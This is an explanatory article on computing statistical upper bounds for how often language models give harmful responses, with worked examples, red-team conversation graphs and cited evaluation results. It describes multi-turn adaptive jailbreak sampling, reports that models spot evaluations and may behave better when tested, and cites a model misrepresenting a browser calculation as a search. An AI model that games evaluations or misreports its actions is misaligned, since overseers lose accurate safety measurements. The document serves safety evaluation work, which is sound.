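# Statistical bounds on how often a language model gives harmful responses

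## What a bound on the harmful-response rate says

A large language model can give harmful responses, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Before releasing a model, developers therefore send it a set of prompts, label each response harmful or harmless, and count the harmful ones. From this count they can calculate a statistical bound, which is an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the true rate of harmful responses. The bound applies to responses the model has not yet written.

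Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from one source, collects one response to each from a chat assistant, and finds none harmful. The developer then claims with 95% confidence that the harmful-response rate is below 0.1%. That bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, and the arithmetic is correct. But the claim has no definite meaning until the developer specifies the model and its settings, the source of the prompts, the judge, the unit of testing and the confidence level.

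### What the developer must fix first

A bound on the harmful-response rate applies to a model with particular weights (the numbers that training produces), a particular system prompt (standing instructions that precede every chat) and a particular temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and got no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a toy true/false test in which lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from two thirds to three quarters, with the same weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires the weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and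 prompt distribution to stay the same between certification and deployment. If a developer rewrites the system prompt after the test, the bound no longer covers the deployed model.

The prompt distribution, D, is the rule by which the tester draws prompts at random, and it assigns each prompt a probability. Without such a rule, the harmful-response rate measured on 3,000 prompts applies only to those prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language in which the tester writes D as a program that generates prompts. A typical specification in *Lumos* would require the model to respond safely with probability at least 0.99 to a prompt drawn from a given distribution of harm-eliciting prompts.

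The judge is whatever labels the responses. Nazeri and colleagues allow it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and their mathematics is the same for all three. However, Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline responses, gives a higher rate for the same model. So "harmful" in the developer's claim means only harmful according to the judge used.

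The rate of harmful responses depends on whether testers count prompts, responses or conversations. Kaur's example is the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four cases among 328 prompts of a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, that gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Chaudhary and colleagues describe tests that use a whole conversation as the unit. These tests lead a model through a chain of related questions and count a failure if any turn produces harm, so the rate per conversation is at least as high as the rate per turn. In the running example, the unit is one prompt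 with one response and no follow-up.

The confidence level is a choice too. The same 3,000 clean responses that support 0.1% at 95% support only about 0.15% at 99%.

### The rate as an average

If the same prompt x is sent to the assistant many times, the share of harmful responses settles towards a number p(x). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this number the prompt's elicitation probability. It is often small but not zero. They found that even jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that seem to fail will sometimes get useful instructions out of a model after enough repeated sampling.

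The harmful-response rate r is the average of these probabilities over D:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Each prompt counts toward the harmful-response rate in proportion to how often D produces it. A prompt that D never produces does not count, even if the assistant always responds to it harmfully.

This quantity has two sources of randomness, the draw of the prompt and the model's own sampling. The developer's test includes both, but research papers often isolate one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run their models at temperature 0, where the same prompt always gets the same output, so every p(x) is 0 or 1 and only the prompts are random. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling.

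Two assistants can have the same harmful-response rate even if the risk is spread differently across prompts. Suppose that for one assistant, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, while for the other, one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the rest never do. Both have a rate of exactly 0.1%. A test with one response per prompt cannot distinguish them even in principle, because each trial has a 0.1% chance of harm in both cases. Asking each prompt five times would distinguish them, because the second assistant's harmful responses would come in groups of five.

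Sampling five responses to each of the 3,000 prompts would not be equivalent to running 15,000 separate tests. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's sampling, and repeated sampling reduces only the second part. The assistant with the always-failing prompts has no sampling variance, so the developer would learn nothing more about r from the extra 12,000 responses.

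The developer could also make a more modest claim, about only these 3,000 prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations. The developer's 0.1% is a claim about the wider population of prompts, so it should include the uncertainty from drawing the prompts.

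### What 95% confidence means

If the developer repeated the entire test many times, with 3,000 new prompts each time, the true rate would stay the same but the upper confidence bound would vary. A 95% procedure gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of such runs. For example, if the assistant's true rate were exactly 0.1%, a little under 5% of the runs would produce no harmful responses.

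The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular assistant has a rate below 0.1%. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call the probability reading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory in the 1930s, on whether one may attach the percentage to an interval already computed: "The answer is obviously in the negative". The misreading is still common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found it often in a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, some of them statisticians and methodology teachers.

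A hypothetical example shows how much the two readings can differ. A laboratory tests 1,000 model versions on 3,000 prompts each. Of these versions, 990 have a true harmful-response rate of 0.12%, and ten never give a harmful response. About 27 of the 990 will give no harmful responses in the test by chance, and neither will the ten perfect versions. All 37 are then declared "below 0.1% with 95% confidence". That claim is wrong in 27 of the 1,000 tests, which is within the procedure's 5% error limit, but it is also wrong for 27 of the 37 versions that received it.

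The misreading sometimes does little harm in practice. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible would, after 3,000 clean responses, put about 95% probability on a rate below 0.1%. It can mislead when there are good reasons not to start from that assumption, as in the laboratory above. The test result then has to be combined with those reasons. Kaur gives the formula for this, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. After 3,000 clean responses, the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall to about 0.22 times their prior value, which is real evidence against the higher rate but much weaker than "95%" suggests.

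Computer scientists often write the same guarantee in the language of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Two small numbers carry it. The ceiling on the rate is ε, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample has misled the tester. If S stands for the whole test, prompts and responses, then

$$\Pr_S\,[\,r \le \varepsilon(S)\,] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In the running example, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, so the bound claims with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of responses are safe. A common mistake is to read the 95% as the share of safe responses. The probability in the formula is over S because the assistant existed before the test, so r is fixed and only ε(S) varies from one test to the next. If the tester uses the sample to build something, such as a safety filter tuned on test data, the failure probability of the finished object also depends on which samples the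 tester drew. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) treats that case.

### An average, one prompt, every prompt

The developer's claim concerns an average over D. Two other claims sound similar and need different evidence.

A claim about one prompt x bounds p(x), and a tester can sometimes establish that bound with certainty instead of at a confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible responses to a prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find, which gives a lower limit on p(x) with no sampling error. *BEAVER* (2025) likewise computes deterministic bounds for a single prompt, then draws many prompts to estimate what share of D is risky, where "risky" can mean, for example, a more than 10% chance of printing a leaked email address. That share is also a different quantity from r. If one prompt in a thousand exceeds the 10% line, all the others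 may be just under it, and r could be as high as 10.1%.

A bound on the average rate r also loosely limits how many prompts can have a high elicitation probability. If r is at most 0.1%, then at most one prompt in 500, weighted by D, can have an elicitation probability of a half or more, and at most one in a thousand can elicit a harmful response every time. The developer's claim would still hold if one in a thousand did, and those prompts might all concern one topic or be in one language that the safety training neglected. A user who finds such a prompt can pass the wording on, and the traffic then no longer resembles D. Attackers do this on purpose. Even if the traffic does follow D, a million requests a day at a rate of 0.1% produce about a thousand harmful responses a day.

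Most people want a guarantee that covers every prompt. Research on verifying neural networks has long had a version of this. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) contrasts worst-case verification, which checks a safety property for all inputs in a bounded set, with probabilistic verification, which treats the input as random. Worst-case guarantees for language models currently seem out of reach. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model's internal states towards a region learned as safe, explicitly offers no such guarantee, because safety data are finite while the number of possible generations is vast, and because an internal state classified as safe can still lead to unsafe text. Chaudhary and colleagues think isolated failures are inevitable in so large an input space and call statistical certification the strongest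 guarantee attainable for real deployments. They have a certification tool to promote, but nobody has yet proved them wrong by showing an every-prompt guarantee for a modern assistant.

If, after the test, a colleague finds by hand one prompt that gets a harmful response every time, the every-prompt claim is false. The 0.1% bound on the average can still hold, because that prompt may have almost no probability under D.

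### Independence and exchangeability

The developer's figure also assumes that the 3,000 tests are independent, meaning that once D and the assistant are fixed, the result of one test gives no information about the result of any other. Tests are not independent if one person wrote the prompts by rewording the same 30 questions, since an assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. They are also not independent if the assistant remembers earlier conversations and the tester doesn't reset it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counts trials as independent as long as the network does not carry information from one trial into another.

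Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the examples would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. An ace on the table makes another ace less likely, but before any cards are turned over, the seventh is as likely to be an ace as the first. A test set and the next user's message are exchangeable if that message could have landed anywhere in the test set with equal probability. Some methods for setting safety filters require only exchangeability.

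The developer's bound requires more than exchangeable prompts. Suppose the developer picks one of ten subjects at random and draws all 3,000 prompts from it. The prompts are exchangeable, because every order of them is equally probable. But if the assistant always fails on one of the ten subjects and never on the rest, its true failure rate over all ten is 10%, and nine in ten such tests produce no failures.

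## Choosing the distribution of test prompts

The developer in the running example drew 3,000 prompts from one source, so the 0.1% applies only to prompts from that source. Testers usually take prompts from a public benchmark, logs of real conversations, another language model, or a program that builds prompts by a stated rule. These sources differ in cost, in what they leave out, and in whether a tester can make the independent draws that the bound requires.

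### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a fixed list of prompts. HarmBench, for example, contains harmful requests, and ToxicChat contains several thousand user messages with human labels for toxicity. These lists are nearly free to use, and researchers can compare their results with those of other groups that used the same list.

If the developer sends every prompt on a fixed list, the only randomness comes from the model's sampling of responses. Drawing prompts from the list at random, with replacement, gives independent draws, but the bound then covers only the list. To extend the bound beyond the list, the developer has to name a larger population from which the list is a random sample, and often there isn't one. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested moderation filters on 1,250 prompts that trained annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm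 at four levels of severity. They state that rates on this set do not estimate how common harm is in production. Other annotators would have written a different list, and the probability of getting either list is unknown.

Prompts from a public list may also have been in the assistant's training data. In Hu and colleagues' second test, on ToxicChat, 2,801 of the 5,654 prompts came from the part of the dataset used to train the filter under test. They repeated the analysis without those prompts, and their ranking of the configurations did not change. A developer who doesn't know exactly what was in the assistant's training data can't make that check.

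Benchmark prompts can also look like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from production. If a model being tested behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of harmful responses will be too low, and the count of those responses won't show the error.

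### Logged traffic

Most readers would take "the harmful-response rate" to mean the rate in actual use, and a log of past conversations comes closest to that. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to that message and had an unreleased model write the next response. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

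Even this log leaves out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as temporary chats, employees, business accounts, programmatic access and conversations with attached files. Sampling by message also gives someone who sends 200 messages 200 times the weight of someone who sends one. The earlier assistant turns in each conversation come from the old model, so the test cannot show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

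Uniform draws from a log are independent draws from that log, but not from next month's traffic, which may differ. Very rare failures will also probably not appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would be unlikely to contain. The system that replays the logged prompts must also match the real product. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, and they attributed most of the gap to differences between the replay system and the live one.

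Only the company that runs the assistant has its logs. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication, though it predicted ChatGPT's failure rates less accurately than recent logs did. Using logs also raises privacy concerns. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out that checking a classifier by hand on production traffic exposes users' conversations to human reviewers, and proposes synthetic or public data for testing before release.

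### Prompts written by a model

A tester without logs can have a language model write the prompts, using an instruction such as "write a message that a worried parent might send to a medical chatbot". This is cheap, doesn't expose anyone's conversations and works for any subject or language.

The draws are independent if each prompt comes from a fresh call with the same instruction, model version and settings. Asking for all 3,000 prompts in one chat breaks independence because the earlier prompts influence the later ones. Deleting near-duplicates afterwards also breaks it. An unannounced model update can too, since many commercial model names are aliases that providers can point to a newer version.

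The larger difficulty is that D is now whatever that model tends to write in answer to that instruction, and nobody knows how closely this matches what real users write. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Grok-3 rewrote each harmful query in a set 25 times, and the probability of a harmful response sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude between a query and its rewrites. Two instructions that look equivalent to a person could therefore produce prompts with very different harmful-response rates. A bound on model-written prompts should come with the exact instruction, the model version and the settings, because others need them to draw from the same D.

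### Distributions written as programs

Lumos, the language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed for writing D as code, makes the rule explicit. A Lumos program begins with a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node holds a piece of text, such as a question or the name of a drug, and an edge joins two related pieces. The next line sets the tolerated error (say 5%), the number of runs, n, and the method for computing the bound, such as Clopper–Pearson. The lines after that describe a single test:

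1. Pick one or more nodes at random, with probabilities that the tester sets.
2. Insert their text into a template to make a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to the model and pass the response to a judge.
4. Return the judge's verdict, 1 or 0.

Lumos executes these lines n times from the same starting state, with fresh random numbers each time, and computes the bound from the n verdicts. The choices within one run may depend on each other, as when the second question in a conversation has to relate to the first. But the runs are independent of each other only if no outside tool carries information from one run to the next and every tool behaves the same way throughout. A judge model, for example, needs a new session for every verdict.

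Writing the program takes some work, although Chaudhary and colleagues got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce correct Lumos programs from plain descriptions after refining the descriptions up to three times. Nearly all the computing time is spent waiting for the tested model. The main weakness is that the program can only produce what its author put into the graph, so the prompts are independent and have known probabilities, but they come from a population that the tester invented.

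Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test models that answer questions about images of driving scenes, with 200 draws for each combination of task and weather. When asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was, the model Qwen2-VL answered correctly with a probability between 78% and 88% in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain, at 95% confidence. The wrong answer here is an unnecessary refusal to turn, although they call the failures in rain unsafe. On a different question, whether the car needed to stop, the same model did better in rain (79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%). Its measured performance in rain therefore depends on which question the program specifies.

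### Conversations drawn from a graph of questions

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed use of such distributions for harmful responses. Its framework, C3LLM, bounds the probability that a model gives dangerous information at some point in a five-question conversation. The paper argues that fixed benchmarks cover too few of the possible conversations. A benchmark of 20 five-question conversations can expose at most 20 failures, but the same 100 questions can form ten billion sequences of five.

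Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models proposed related people or books and wrote five milder questions about each one. For a goal about explosives, a question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history. After removing duplicates, the researchers kept 100 questions per goal. They then joined two questions with an edge if their similarity in meaning, on a standard measure with a maximum of 1, was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that joined questions were related but not near-copies.

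They drew conversations from this graph under four rules, none of which repeats a question within a conversation:

- **Random node with jailbreak.** Each question comes at random from the 100, whatever came before it. With probability 0.2, a jailbreak text precedes the question.
- **Graph path.** The rule picks the last question at random and works backwards along edges, so that neighbouring questions are related.
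- **Graph path with a harmful ending.** This works in the same way, but the last question must be similar to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive with rejection.** The first question is random, and each later one is a neighbour of the one before. If the model answered, neighbours at least as close to the harmful goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. If the model refused, the neighbours further from the goal get the higher weight.

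Suppose a question has ten neighbours closer to the goal and ten further away. The adaptive rule moves closer with probability 25/35, or about 71%, after an answer and about 29% after a refusal.

For each goal and rule, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, used GPT-4o as the judge and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. With 68 goals and four rules, this comes to 68,000 responses per model. The table gives the median lower and upper limits, in per cent, across the goals in each category.

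| Model | Random node with jailbreak | Graph path | Graph path, harmful ending | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological** | | | | |
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–45.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
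| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
| **Cybercrime** | | | | |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
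| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |

Because the limits are medians, each cell describes a typical goal and is not a confidence interval for the whole category. The test is also better at showing danger than at showing safety. A model that never fails in 50 conversations still gets an upper limit of 7.1%, about 70 times the figure in the running example.

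The rate of harmful responses depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4's interval is 2.8–20.5% under random questions with jailbreaks and 19.5–46.7% under the adaptive rule, while DeepSeek-R1's falls from 72.1–93.5% to 54.3–81.3%. No rule is hardest for every model, so a tester can't make a bound safe for all models by choosing the hardest distribution. The distribution also affects how models compare. On chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have identical intervals under random questions with jailbreaks, but Mistral Large's is much higher under the adaptive rule.

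The bounds also depend on the subject of the prompts. On a third HarmBench category, general illegal activity, Claude Sonnet 4's interval under the adaptive rule was only 0.5–13.7%. Settings that look like technical details can affect the bounds too. When Wang and colleagues raised the probability of inserting a jailbreak above 0.2, the bounds for the weaker models generally rose, while those for Claude and gpt-oss stayed low and flat.

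The adaptive rule is a sampling rule that the testers fixed before the test. It reacts to refusals within a conversation, but it chooses only among the 100 prepared questions and carries nothing over to the next conversation, so the 50 conversations are independent and the interval is valid. The interval does not cover a real attacker, who could keep the conversation that worked best, reword it and try again. "The same distribution" here means the same rule, and two models tested under it may see quite different prompts because the rule's choices depend on what each model refuses.

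Wang and colleagues also compared their results with simpler tests on the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rule. It exceeded the failure rate on the same questions asked in their original groups of five by that much in only 22 combinations. Most of the extra risk that C3LLM found for this model seems to come from asking questions in a conversation, and much less from the choice of random rule.

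### Ordinary traffic or harmful requests

C3LLM's questions all lead towards a harmful goal. Such conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, so a tester has to decide whether to sample traffic as it comes or to include a larger share of harmful requests.

A sample of ordinary traffic gives the failure rate that users experience, but it contains few failures to study. Williams and colleagues compare failure rates in production with those on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 responses in production and on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts for violence. At those rates, 3,000 ordinary prompts would produce an average of 0.4 responses with disallowed violent content, while 3,000 of the challenging prompts would produce about 500.

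The ratio between the failure rate on challenging prompts and the rate in production varies by category. For violence, the rate on challenging prompts was about 1,200 times the production rate, and for sexual content it was about 60 times. For extremism, the challenging prompts produced no failures in any of the four releases, while the production rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Finding no failures on challenging prompts therefore doesn't bound the failure rate in production.

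Some testers use enriched prompts only to compare systems, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Hu and colleagues compared filters placed before the model, after it, or in both positions. The placements ranked in the same order on their hand-written prompts as on ToxicChat, and a replay of 150,454 production inputs showed changes in the same direction at much smaller rates. But Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a category's production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in seven of these cases, while replayed traffic did so in 12. Filters may be easier to rank with enriched prompts than successive models are, because a new model can fix the old failures that the prompts record and introduce new ones.

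Enriched prompts are most convincing when they show that a problem exists. With 300 independent prompts per task, *BEAVER* showed with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the contexts in an adversarial privacy distribution were risky. This is a problem for those models even if such contexts are rare.

### Testing strata separately

A tester who knows how common harmful requests are can get both kinds of information from one test. The method is to divide the traffic into groups, called strata, sample at random within each, and weight the results by each stratum's share of traffic. If stratum s has share w_s and harmful-response rate r_s, then

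$$r = \sum_s w_s\, r_s$$

Suppose an automatic classifier marks 1% of the prompts in the developer's whole log as harmful requests. An ordinary sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about 30 of them. If none of the 3,000 responses were harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would be 0.1% for traffic as a whole, but about 10% for harmful requests, because that bound rests on only about 30 tests.

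The developer instead draws 3,000 prompts at random from the ordinary stratum and 1,000 from the harmful-request stratum. The first group gives no harmful responses and the second gives 20, which is 2%. The estimate for all traffic is

$$0.99 \times 0\% + 0.01 \times 2\% = 0.02\%$$

or one response in 5,000. Simply pooling the counts would give 20 out of 4,000, or 0.5%. That is 25 times too high, because harmful requests make up a quarter of the test but a hundredth of the traffic.

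For an upper bound at 95% confidence, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each stratum. The limits are then 0.123% for ordinary prompts and 3.07% for harmful requests, and the weighted sum is

$$0.99 \times 0.123\% + 0.01 \times 3.07\% \approx 0.15\%$$

This bound is higher than the 0.1% from the simple test, even though the developer used 1,000 more prompts. About four fifths of it comes from the ordinary stratum, where the model gave no harmful responses, so further tests on harmful requests would barely lower it. To lower it substantially, the developer has to test more ordinary prompts.

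The extra tests show that people who ask for something harmful get it about 2% of the time, and very probably no more than about 3%. An ordinary sample of 4,000 prompts could have missed this, because at a rate of 0.02% it has a 45% chance of containing no harmful responses.

The strata also make it easy to change the weights without running new tests. If harmful requests grew to 5% of traffic, the estimate would rise to 0.1% and the bound to about 0.27%. Reweighting is valid only if the mix of prompts within each stratum stays the same.

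The weighted result holds even if the classifier that sorts the log makes mistakes. Harmful requests that it puts in the ordinary stratum still count there with the right weight, as long as the same classifier defines the strata and measures their shares. Errors only make the strata less distinct, so separating them helps the test less. Not knowing the shares is a bigger problem, because a tester who has only a benchmark of harmful requests, and no log showing how common they are, has no weight to apply and can report only the rate on harmful requests. Separate strata are worthwhile when the shares are known and the failures are probably concentrated in a small part of the traffic, or when readers want a separate figure for that part.

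## Computing the bound from the test results

Once the developer has chosen the prompt distribution, the judge and the unit of testing, the bound depends on three numbers: the number of tests n, the number of harmful responses k, and the confidence level. The formulas below assume that the tests are independent and the judge's labels are correct. Dependent prompts and judge errors require separate corrections.

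### When no response is harmful

Let p be a candidate value for the harmful-response rate. If p were the true rate, each test would end harmlessly with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests would all end harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^n. In the running example, n is 3,000. If the true rate were 0.01%, all 3,000 tests would end harmlessly 74% of the time. If it were 0.2%, they would all end harmlessly only about 0.25% of the time.

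So the higher the candidate rate, the harder it is to explain the clean result as luck. The zero-failure bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean test has fallen to exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p = 0.05^{1/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 3,000 tests, 0.05^(1/3000) is 0.999002, and the bound is 0.0998%. This is where the developer's "below 0.1%" comes from.

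We can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful responses is at most 0.0998%, because if it were higher, the chance of seeing none in the test would be less than 5%.

The shortcut 3/n comes from rewriting 0.05^(1/n) as e^(−2.996/n), since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. Both steps round upwards, so the rule of three is never below the exact bound. It is accurate even for small tests, giving 15% at n = 20, where the exact figure is 14%. For other confidence levels only the numerator changes, to 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

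Some published bounds use 3.7 instead of 3. Nazeri and colleagues compute a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so their zero-failure formula has 0.025 where the one above has 0.05. For 3,000 clean tests, their upper limit is 0.123%. Wang and colleagues also used a two-sided interval and got an upper limit of 7.1% for 50 clean conversations, where a one-sided calculation would give 5.8%. Both conventions are legitimate, but a reader comparing two bounds has to know which one each tester used.

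### The rule of three in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule famous in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, credits them with proposing the rule first, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, also cites a 1981 note by Louis.

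Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. No major blood-vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb were reported in any series, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the method of choice on the basis of one series.

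Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for Europe, Japan and the United States, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It accepts 100 patients treated for a year, and notes that if none has a serious adverse event, the true one-year rate is probably no greater than 3%. It expects about 1,500 people in total to take the drug before approval. If none of them had a particular adverse event, the bound on its rate would be 0.2%. The guideline doesn't expect these trials to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. An event at exactly that rate has about a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 people.

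The US drug regulator's guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (FDA, 2005) accepts that some risks will appear only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug. It also recommends that the 1,500 include only people who took repeated doses, because liver damage and some other harms often don't appear after a single dose. The running example, with one prompt and no follow-up, is closer to a single-dose trial.

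### When some responses are harmful

Suppose that the developer finds two harmful responses among the 3,000. The reasoning stays the same, except that the event to explain is now "two or fewer harmful responses" instead of "none". In general, the upper bound for k failures is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

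Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly j failures. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and with k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound. For larger k, solving by hand is impractical, but the solution is the 95% point of a beta distribution (a family of probability curves between 0 and 1) with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute. In Excel, the bound for two failures in 3,000 is BETA.INV(0.95, 3, 2998).

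| Harmful responses in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% with this many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0998% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.210% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.258% | 7,752 |
| 4 | 0.133% | 0.305% | 9,151 |
| 5 | 0.167% | 0.350% | 10,511 |

A single harmful response raises the bound by more than half. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the bound for one prompt over the course of a test and found that it fell slightly with every harmless response and jumped with each harmful one. They count this among the method's drawbacks, but a valid bound probably could not avoid it, since a single failure is strong evidence when so few are expected.

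Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact, but its error rate is usually below the stated 5%. Failures come in whole numbers, so only certain bounds are possible. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.12%, the bound from 3,000 tests is too low only when there are no failures, because a single failure gives a bound of 0.158%. The chance of no failures at that rate is 2.7%, so the bound's error rate is also 2.7%. If the true rate is 0.05%, the bound is never too low, because the lowest possible bound is 0.0998%.

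The formula taught in most introductory statistics courses works badly when a test finds few or no failures. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, and it calculates the standard error from that same rate. With no failures, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the bound is zero too. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events. With one failure in 3,000, the formula gives 0.088%, which is lower than the exact bound for a test with no failures.

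### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.2%

Many machine-learning papers compute confidence bounds from Hoeffding's inequality instead. It limits how far an average of n independent scores, each between 0 and 1, can fall below its expected value. As a 95% upper bound on the harmful-response rate r, it becomes

$$r \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

When a test of 3,000 prompts produces no harmful responses, this bound is 2.23%, about 22 times the exact bound. Both bounds are valid for the same data.

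The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the scores. It has to hold for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, including one in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1, which has a variance of 0.25. Yes/no results with a failure rate of 0.1% have a variance of about 0.001, some 250 times smaller. At a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n is roughly e^(−np), but Hoeffding's inequality only limits it to the much larger e^(−2np²). At a rate of 2.23%, for example, the inequality puts the chance of 3,000 harmless responses at up to 5%, while the actual chance is less than one in 10^29.

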